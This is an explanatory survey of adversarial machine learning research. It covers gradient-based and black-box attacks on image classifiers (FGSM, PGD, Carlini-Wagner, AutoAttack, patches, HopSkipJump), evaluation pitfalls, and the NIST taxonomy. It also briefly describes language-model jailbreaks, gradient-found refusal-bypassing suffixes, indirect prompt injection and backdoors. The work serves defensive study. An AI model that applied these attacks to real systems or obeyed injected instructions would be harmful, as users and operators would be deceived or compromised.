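# Adversarial robustness research: its attacks, its defences, and its maturity compared with interpretability

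## What adversarial machine learning studies

Adversarial machine learning studies how people can deliberately make learned models fail, and how to prevent it. A learned model, such as a spam filter, an image classifier or a chatbot, is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. The field's best-known example is from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time. GoogLeNet labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every colour value up or down by the same tiny amount, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, using a calculation on the network itself to choose each direction. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

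An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared such changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Changes computed to mislead a particular network reduced its accuracy on those digits to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

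Researchers in the field study how small a change is enough to fool a model and how much an attacker has to know to find it. They also study whether training can remove the weakness, whether anyone can prove that it is gone, and how to tell a working defence from one that has only met weak attacks. GoogLeNet is long out of use, but theorists still study the effect. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also opens with the example of a panda.

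### From spam filters to language models

The problem is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988. It became a practical problem with email spam. Early filters classified messages by their words, and spammers soon learned to add words typical of legitimate mail and to break up suspicious words with punctuation.

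Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this as a game with costs on both sides in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Their filter adds up the evidence from each word and blocks a message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of word changes that brings the total back under the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. The filter's designer then trains a new filter to account for those changes. The researchers assumed that each player knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter, which is rarely true. A year later, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge in *Adversarial Learning* and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it.

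These filters were linear, meaning that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and for some years researchers hoped that more complicated models would be safer. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, attacked it as aggressively as they could conceive, and got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear version. But their attack was suited to linear models. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) instead used the gradient of the classifier's score to find the changes to the input that would lower the score fastest. They easily evaded nonlinear detectors, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that detectors of the kind they had thought robust were also vulnerable. Many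 defences since then have looked strong until someone designed an attack for them.

Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples independently and, by Biggio and Roli's account, without security in mind. To see which features deep networks had learned, they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected visible changes to the background or the object's shape, but the changes were almost imperceptible and made the network label several unrelated photographs "ostrich".

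Interest then grew fast. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures in about two years, and Vassilev and colleagues counted over 11,000 references across the whole field between 2021 and July 2024. Much of the work after 2017 used a common test on small images that came out of a training method by Madry and colleagues. From 2023, attention turned to language models. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Zou and colleagues used gradients to find strings of text that got past several models' refusals when added to a request.

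### Stating a threat model

A claim that a model is robust means little unless its author describes the attacker. This description, called the threat model, covers what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and colleagues organised it under goal, knowledge and capability, and later work has largely kept those headings. Here are two examples, one for a spam filter and one for an image classifier in a typical laboratory test.

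| | Spam filter | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Have a junk message delivered as honest mail | Get any wrong label, or one chosen label such as "gibbon" |
| Knowledge | Some words typical of honest mail and of junk; perhaps the filter's verdicts on trial messages | The model's weights and gradients |
| Capability | Edit the attacker's own messages, up to a certain number of words, while they still sell the product | Change every pixel of a finished image, none by more than a fixed amount; no access to training data |

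The entries under "knowledge" range from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Few real attackers have white-box access, but white-box tests are common because they show the worst case. Even a black-box attacker always knows something about the model. As Biggio and Roli point out, anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

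Researchers disagree about whether a white-box attacker should also know the defences around the model. Vassilev and colleagues assume that the attacker does. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, accept that an attacker may know the classifier but find it less plausible that the same attacker knows every detector deployed beside it. Their view is reasonable for many real attacks, but assuming that the attacker knows the defences is still better for judging a defence, because a detector that works only while it is secret fails once an attacker finds out about it.

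Laboratory assumptions about an attacker differ most from practice on capability, meaning what the attacker can change. A spammer can edit a message only so much before it no longer sells anything. Someone attacking a PDF classifier can add content to a file but cannot simply remove what is there. The limit on changes to images, by contrast, is a convention based on what people fail to notice, and a real attacker may have no reason to respect it. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples must involve the smallest possible change. An attacker allowed a certain amount of change would use all of it to maximise the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

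Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study Vassilev and colleagues report, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing gradients.

### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers define "a small change" precisely by treating an image as a list of numbers and measuring the distance between the original list and the altered one. They mostly use two distances. The ℓ∞ distance (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

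A toy image might have four grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. If they change by +3, −4, 0 and 0, the ℓ∞ distance is 4 and the ℓ2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. If all four change by 4, the ℓ∞ distance is still 4 but the ℓ2 distance rises to √64 = 8. An ℓ∞ limit therefore lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, while an ℓ2 limit also permits a large change in one place if the rest of the image barely changes.

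The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance an attacker may move an input. Talluri gives the standard budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes, as ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance. Software usually rescales brightness from 0–255 to 0–1, so 8/255 means that no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. The panda image needed a change of roughly one step.

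A robustness figure for one distance does not apply to another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, three per pixel. An attacker who changes every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 moves the image by 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, in ℓ2 distance. Changing a single value from 0 to its maximum of 1 moves the image by only 1 in ℓ2 distance, but that change is almost 32 times the ℓ∞ budget.

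### Ordinary loss and worst-case loss

Given a budget, the difference between ordinary and robust training can be written in one line. Training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce its loss, L, a number that is large when the model answers badly. Below, x is an input, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change to x, and E is the average over the data.

| Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss |
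|---|---|
| min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ] | min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] |

In ordinary machine learning, the designer wants good answers on the data as they come. In the adversarial setting, the designer wants good answers even after an attacker has picked the most damaging change within the allowed budget, separately for each input. Biggio and Roli describe this as robust optimisation, a minimax problem that researchers had already worked on for simpler classifiers before deep networks became dominant.

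Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 test images correctly, but for 60 of those 95, some change within the budget would make the model label the image incorrectly. Its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its worst-case accuracy is 35%. Testing on more unmodified images would not reveal this difference.

The inner maximum is hard to compute. Goodfellow and colleagues give an exact solution for a linear model with two classes: the attacker shifts every feature by ε in whichever direction increases the loss, which changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the score changes by 0.1. Deep networks allow no such shortcut, so researchers estimate the maximum by running attacks. An attack that fails may have missed a perturbation that would have worked. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack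 tried, is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

### The NIST taxonomy

The worst-case loss describes one kind of attack, on a finished model through its inputs. The NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2, current edition March 2025) also covers the others. In it, Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive systems, which assign labels or numbers, separately from generative ones, which produce text, images or sound. For each type of system, they sort attacks by what the attacker violates. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, an attack on integrity makes it give the answers the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy extracts information. For generative systems they add a fourth category, misuse. The taxonomy does not cover conventional break-ins or accidental errors.

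Evasion, the subject of all the examples so far, violates a model's integrity after training. Poisoning happens earlier, through the training data or the model's parameters, and can either ruin a model for everyone or plant a particular error. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that plants a behaviour which appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It is the only attack in the predictive half of the taxonomy that needs control of both the training data and the later inputs.

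In misuse, the attacker is often the model's user. A jailbreak gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and the harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them against its user's purpose. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many such weaknesses to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. They compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack that sends commands to a database through a form meant for data.

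Privacy attacks try to extract confidential information about a model or its training data. An attacker who queries a trained model may learn whether a certain person's record was in the training data (membership inference), estimate how many records share a sensitive trait (property inference), or reconstruct the records themselves. In model extraction, the attacker uses queries to copy the model, which Tramèr and colleagues first demonstrated on several online prediction services. An imperfect copy that performs similarly is enough to prepare evasion attacks on the original. The main protection for training data is differential privacy, which puts a mathematical bound on how much a system's output can reveal about any one record. It does not guard against model extraction. Its strength parameter is also written ε but is unrelated to the perturbation budget.

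### What interpretability research tries to do

Interpretability research tries to make a model's decisions or inner workings understandable to people. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the computations inside a network. Interpretability and adversarial research have been close from the start, and the first half of Szegedy and colleagues' paper is interpretability work. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit of a network and found that these shared a visible feature, such as a diagonal stroke. Images selected using random mixtures of units looked just as coherent, which cast doubt on interpreting units one at a time. Adversarial examples can also be used to interpret networks, and the survey *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) includes them among its methods as a way to show where a network's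 perception differs from a person's. An attack's success can be judged by whether the label changes, whereas an explanation of a network needs a separate check that it is right.

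## Attacking a classifier through its gradients

A neural network learns by gradient descent. For each batch of training images, a program computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation can give the gradient for an image's colour values instead. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and moves the colour values in the direction that raises the loss.

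| Training step | Attack step |
|---|---|
| θ ← θ − η · ∇θL(θ, x, y) | x ← x + α · ∇xL(θ, x, y) |

∇θ is the gradient with respect to the weights, ∇x is the gradient with respect to the image, and η and α are step sizes. Computing ∇x requires white-box access. The attacker must also keep the altered image within a limit, usually the perturbation budget.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues made their panda image in a single step, with what they called the fast gradient sign method:

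x′ = x + ε · sign(∇xL(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns every positive number in the gradient into +1 and every negative number into −1, so each colour value moves by ε. For the two-class linear model described earlier, this step is the exact worst case. The formula gives an untargeted attack, which aims at any wrong label. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label.

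The method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it made a simple linear classifier mislabel 99.9% of test images of handwritten digits. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

### A linear example

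Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may move each value by 8/255. Moving one value changes the score by only 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.0016. But if the attacker matches the direction of every move to the sign of its weight, all the contributions add up:

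3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so the score moves by about

√3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.09

The two altered images are equally far from the original in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distance. If the original score is 2 in favour of the correct class, a logistic model (a linear model that turns its score into a probability) gives that class 88% confidence. The random change typically shifts this by about one percentage point, while the aligned change lowers it to under 6%.

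The aligned change has √n times the effect of the random one, where n is the number of inputs. That ratio is 2 for four inputs, about 55 for 3,072, and about 518 for a 299×299 colour photograph, which has 268,203 inputs. Models with more inputs often have smaller weights, but that shrinks both effects equally. If the weights varied in size around the same average, the random change would have a somewhat larger effect, while the effect of the aligned change would stay the same because it depends only on that average.

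In high dimension, the attacker gains mostly from knowing the direction, because random noise almost never lines up with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, but it got 99% wrong after a change of 0.25 aligned with the weights. They also trained a deeper network on digits with random noise of ±ε on every pixel, which only reduced its error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 86.2%. How far the linear picture explains the weakness of deep networks is a separate question.

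### Projected gradient descent

A deep network is at best roughly linear, and only near the original image. As the image changes, so does the gradient, and the direction that was best at the start may stop being useful. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) includes results for the single-step fast gradient sign method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% even though the perturbation budget ε grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale.

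Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with several smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points and studied the result, projected gradient descent (PGD), in detail. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
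3. Project: return any value that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted one.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.
5. Restart from another random point, and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each step is

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇xL(θ, x, y)) )

If a pixel has brightness 100 and the budget is 8, it can range from 92 to 108. A run might start the pixel at 105 and move it in steps of 2, first to 107 and then to 109. Since 109 is out of range, the projection returns it to 108.

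An attacker has to choose the step size and the number of steps together. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 with a budget of 8, which lets each pixel value move up or down by 8, a range of 16. Seven steps cover at most 14, so they cannot cross the whole range, but 20 steps can. The table gives the accuracy of two networks they trained to resist attack.

| Attack | Digits, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
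|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network only with the fast gradient sign method would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

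Mądry and colleagues also tested whether a better gradient attack might find images with much higher loss. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The evidence is good for the loss they used and the networks they tried. Later attacks with a different loss lowered the accuracy of one of their CIFAR-10 networks by only about three more percentage points.

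### The Carlini–Wagner attack

In PGD the attacker fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead fixed the outcome, a chosen wrong label t, and looked for the smallest change that produces it. The ℓ2 version of their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

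Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, the network's raw score before it converts scores into probabilities. If "panda" has the highest logit, 6, and the target "gibbon" has 2, then f is 4. It reaches zero when the target's logit equals the highest other logit. With κ = 0, the usual setting, raising the target's logit further doesn't reduce f. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit leads by κ.

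The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label relative to keeping the change to the image small. If c is too low, the image stays as it was, and if it is too high, the image changes more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found a suitable value for each image with 20 rounds of binary search, each using up to 10,000 gradient steps. They kept colour values in the valid range of 0 to 1 by writing the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Afterwards they rounded each colour value to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store.

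They compared seven versions of f. One used cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to a label. For random targets on handwritten digits, it needed an average ℓ2 change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit version. Three other versions failed on about half of the images. Cross-entropy did badly because its gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one, so no single value of c worked along the whole path between them. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) admitted that two of the listed formulas contain mistakes, though the attack does not use them.

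The choice of target made a large difference to older attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested them alongside their own attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with no limit on the size of the change. The fast gradient sign method could always produce some wrong label, but it produced a randomly chosen one on only 2% of images. The iterative version did so on 99% and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 100%. In ℓ∞ distance, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed only a somewhat smaller change than the iterative one, averaging 0.006 against 0.01. Its advantage was larger in ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10, it reached the easiest wrong label with an average change of 0.17, against 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier attack.

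Carlini now thinks that using gradient descent was right but that the attack was too complicated. Each refinement improved it by about 5%, and together they made it slow and hard to understand. Carlini prefers PGD because it is simpler. Searching for the smallest change is still useful because it estimates each image's distance to the nearest wrong answer, and therefore robust accuracy at every budget, while a PGD test gives robust accuracy at only one.

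### AutoAttack

By 2020 a researcher testing a new defence had to choose among many attacks and set the loss, step size and number of steps for each. Poor settings made a defence look stronger than it was. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combined four attacks and fixed all their settings in advance.

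| Part of AutoAttack | What it searches for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label within the budget | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with the DLR loss | Each of the nine likeliest wrong labels, within the budget | 100 steps per label |
| FAB (fast adaptive boundary) | The smallest change that gives each of those nine labels | 100 steps per label |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label within the budget, by random search without gradients | 5,000 queries |

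Auto-PGD is PGD with an automatic step size and momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then more often. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. This lets it explore the permitted region with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

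The other change was to the loss. DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". In its untargeted form, with z for the logits, the loss is

DLR = −( z of the correct class − highest z among the others ) / ( highest z − third-highest z )

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, cross-entropy is about 0.14 and DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the classifier's decision unchanged, but cross-entropy becomes so small that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both it and its gradient to zero. DLR is still −0.5. On 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, Auto-PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. The best standard PGD setting reduced it to 54.84% with cross-entropy, so the new loss helped much more than the automatic step size.

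AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. It uses several attacks because each one fails badly on some network. On one CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, while the DLR version left 0%. On another, FAB found no adversarial images, so accuracy stayed at 79.28%. The two versions of Auto-PGD left 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack left 20.44%. The four attacks together left 18.50%, because they succeeded on partly different images.

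Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack ensemble on 49 published networks without adjusting anything. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13. The exception was a network whose designers had used 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure.

A fixed procedure also made results from different groups comparable, and it took about as much computation as the tests researchers were already running. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted the procedure and had scored more than 120 defences with it by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein had proposed it only as the minimum test for a new defence, because no fixed set of attacks can suit every design.

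Later evidence supports both the components and the use of an ensemble. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of attacks, allowing each 2,000 passes through the network per image. It scored each by how close its changes came to the smallest that any attack had found. For ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, the targeted version of Auto-PGD came first with 97.6%, and the fast gradient sign method scored 62.9%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and none reached 100%, so combining attacks still helps. Scores also depended on the software. For ℓ1 changes, which limit the total of all the individual changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in another library, whose default of five random starts used up the 2,000 passes.

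### Universal perturbations and patches

In the attacks so far, the attacker computes a new change for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change v that would work on most images:

‖v‖∞ ≤ ε and P( label(x + v) ≠ label(x) ) ≥ r

Here r is the share of images that the attacker wants to affect. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever v does not change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to v and projects v back into the budget. It repeats this until v changes the labels of at least a share r of the set.

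With 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, they found a v for each of six networks. Each v changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network and counting labels that were already wrong. Even a v computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of labels on GoogLeNet. The networks gave most of the altered photographs one of a few dominant labels. The v computed for VGG-19 also changed over half of the labels on each of the other five networks.

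A patch limits where the change may be instead of how large it is. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, let the attacker replace a small region of the picture completely. They chose the patch p to maximise

E[ log P( target label | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

where A pastes the patch onto image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. E is an average over random images, locations and transformations, so the patch has to work in many scenes and positions. Researchers call this averaging "expectation over transformation".

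In the best-known demonstration from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), VGG16, an ImageNet network, labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. In further tests, which pasted patches of various sizes into 400 images per size, the patches worked much better than a picture of a real toaster. A patch is plainly visible and exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so robustness to small changes gives no assurance against it. Patches for physical attacks must also work after printing and under changes of lighting and viewpoint. *AdvScene* (2026) tests one fixed patch under controlled changes of view.

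### How a gradient attack fails

When a gradient attack fails, you can usually tell from its progress whether the network is robust or the attack went wrong. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated flawed tests of published defences on 100 images each, looked for signs that the attacks had gone wrong, and repaired the attacks.

| What went wrong | How it showed | Robust accuracy before and after repair |
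|---|---|---|
| The loss vanished because the network was extremely confident | The gradient was zero or impossible to compute | 95% → 1% |
| PGD ran for only 10 steps | The loss was still improving in the last steps | 48% → 0% |
| Very small gradients made the steps too short, and there were only 50 | The loss was still improving, and the attack often failed even without a budget | 77% → 1% |
| The defence altered each image at random, so the gradient kept changing | The loss jumped between almost identical images | 32% → 0% |

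The vanishing loss came from defensive distillation, a training method that made a network's logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner had already traced the problem to gradients being rounded to zero, which the DLR loss also avoids, and they got around it by attacking the logits directly. Against randomised defences, attackers usually use expectation over transformation, which here means averaging the gradient over many random versions of the image before each step.

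A loss that has stopped changing can also be a sign of a poor step size. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss under PGD with a fixed step size often levelled off after a few steps, while Auto-PGD reached a higher loss on the same network. A flat curve therefore shows only that this run has stopped improving, and adding steps may not help.

Some attacks only appeared to fail, because of flaws in the software. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image of a run even if an earlier one had fooled the network. In one test, this hid successful attacks on 23% of the images.

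Testers can also compare gradient attacks with Square Attack, which does not use gradients. Gradients give an attacker more information, so if Square Attack does better, the gradient attacks have probably failed. RobustBench flags such cases. Another check is to remove the perturbation budget. The attacker can then turn any picture into any other, so adversarial examples must exist, and an attack that finds none has failed.

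Pintor and colleagues ran this last check on six defences from recent papers, using both versions of Auto-PGD. For every defence, the attack got stuck on some of the ten images tried, and for one defence it got stuck on all ten. They concluded that the published robustness figures were unreliable. That conclusion may be too strong, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search the small permitted region well. But the results are a reason to try a different loss on those networks before trusting the figures.

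## Attacking without access to the model's internals

Every attack in the last section except Square Attack needs the model's gradients. Companies that run image filters or build cars rarely publish their models, so an outside attacker can use only the information the system exposes. Attacks under this restriction are called black-box attacks, and researchers sort them into three families. A query is one input sent to the target model.

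| Family | What the attacker sees | What the attacker does | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Nothing, or labels for some training images | Attacks a substitute model and sends the results to the target | No queries with a ready-made substitute; 800 to 6,400 to train one for handwritten digits |
| Score-based | A score or probability for every class | Estimates the gradient, or tries random changes and keeps the useful ones | Dozens to hundreds of thousands of queries per image |
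| Decision-based | Only the final label | Starts from an image with a wrong label and moves it towards the original | Thousands to over a million queries per image |

### Transfer attacks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another network trained for the same task. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used this to attack models that returned only labels:

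1. Collect a few suitable inputs, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on those labels.
4. Make a new image from each old one by moving every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the substitute's score for its label. This doubles the collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Run a white-box attack, such as the fast gradient sign method, on the substitute and send the results to the target.

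They tested the method on a digit classifier that they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that kept the model's design and weights hidden. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, they built a training set of 6,400 images for the substitute. The substitute read only 67% of test digits correctly, but at ε = 0.3 the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. With 800 queries to similar services, the method reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon's and 88.94% on Google's. These were easy targets, since all three models only read digits and Amazon's was a simple logistic model.

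Training a substitute works less well on harder tasks. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 in *ZOO* (2017), the Carlini–Wagner attack on a substitute made the target mislabel 25.3% of images, and made it give the label the attacker chose in 5.3% of attempts, even though both networks had the same architecture. An attacker can instead use a public model trained on similar data, which takes no queries. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) points out that success then depends on how similar the two models are. Published success rates are also hard to compare. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found no standard benchmark for transfer attacks and proposed one.

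Transfer attacks can also expose gradient masking, in which a defence makes a model's gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the model's weakness. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit network on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15 and then attacked it using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3. The attack fooled the network on 10.12% of images with the network's own gradients and on 38.54% with a substitute's, because the training had masked the network's own gradients. When they trained the network with ε = 0.3, the transfer attack fooled it on only 1.31% of images.

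### Score-based attacks

If the target returns a probability for each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trial. The attack in *ZOO*, whose name stands for "zeroth order optimization", changes one colour value slightly up and then slightly down:

gradient for value i ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here f is the attack's loss, eᵢ selects the i-th colour value, and h is 0.0001. If the loss is 2.0003 after the upward change and 1.9999 after the downward one, the estimate is 0.0004 / 0.0002 = 2.

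Each estimate takes two queries, so a full gradient for a 299×299 colour photograph would take 536,406. The attack saves queries as follows:

1. Describe the change as a small 32×32 colour image and enlarge it to the size of the photograph.
2. Pick 128 of the small image's 3,072 values at random and estimate their gradients.
3. Move those values in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat.

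This attack fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs, using at most 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses full access to the network, succeeded on all 150 and changed the images about a third as much, measured by ℓ2 distance.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced the random search that later became part of AutoAttack. For ℓ∞ changes, it works as follows:

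1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting the colour values by +ε or −ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, set the shift inside it to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Query the target. Keep the square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next-highest class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Use smaller squares as the search goes on, and stop when the label changes.

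The attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, on every photograph tried with a budget of 0.05, about 13/255. It took 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. On VGG-16 the median was 1, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images. Squares suit convolutional networks, which process an image through small square filters. Changing the same number of scattered pixels instead raised the average to 339 queries.

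Robust networks take far more effort to attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack 50 times, with up to 20,000 queries per run, on the digit network of Mądry and colleagues. It came within 0.12 percentage points of the best white-box result.

### Decision-based attacks

Many deployed systems return only a label. Small changes to the original image usually leave its label the same, so the attacker can't tell which of them helped. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore began on the other side of the decision boundary, where the label is already wrong. Their Boundary Attack works like this:

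1. Start from random noise that the target labels differently from the original or, for a targeted attack, from a real image of the target class.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.
5. Adjust the step sizes to how often steps succeed, and repeat.

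The attack's final changes to the images were about as small as those from the best gradient attacks. But on ResNet-50 it needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, although far fewer were enough to find a change that people would hardly notice.

Boundary Attack throws away every step that restores the correct label, even though such a step shows where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used this information:

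1. Find a point on the boundary by binary search between the original and a mislabelled image.
2. Try about 100 or more small random changes u around that point. Average them, counting each as +u if the label is wrong and −u if it is correct. The result approximates the gradient's direction.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong.
4. Return to the boundary by binary search, and repeat.

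The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original that each attack had reached, with Boundary Attack first and HopSkipJump second.

| Queries per image | CIFAR-10, any wrong label | ImageNet, any wrong label | ImageNet, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 / 0.56 | 36.86 / 9.75 | 87.49 / 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 / 0.21 | 31.95 / 2.30 | 82.91 / 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 2.71 / 0.84 | 40.92 / 10.95 |

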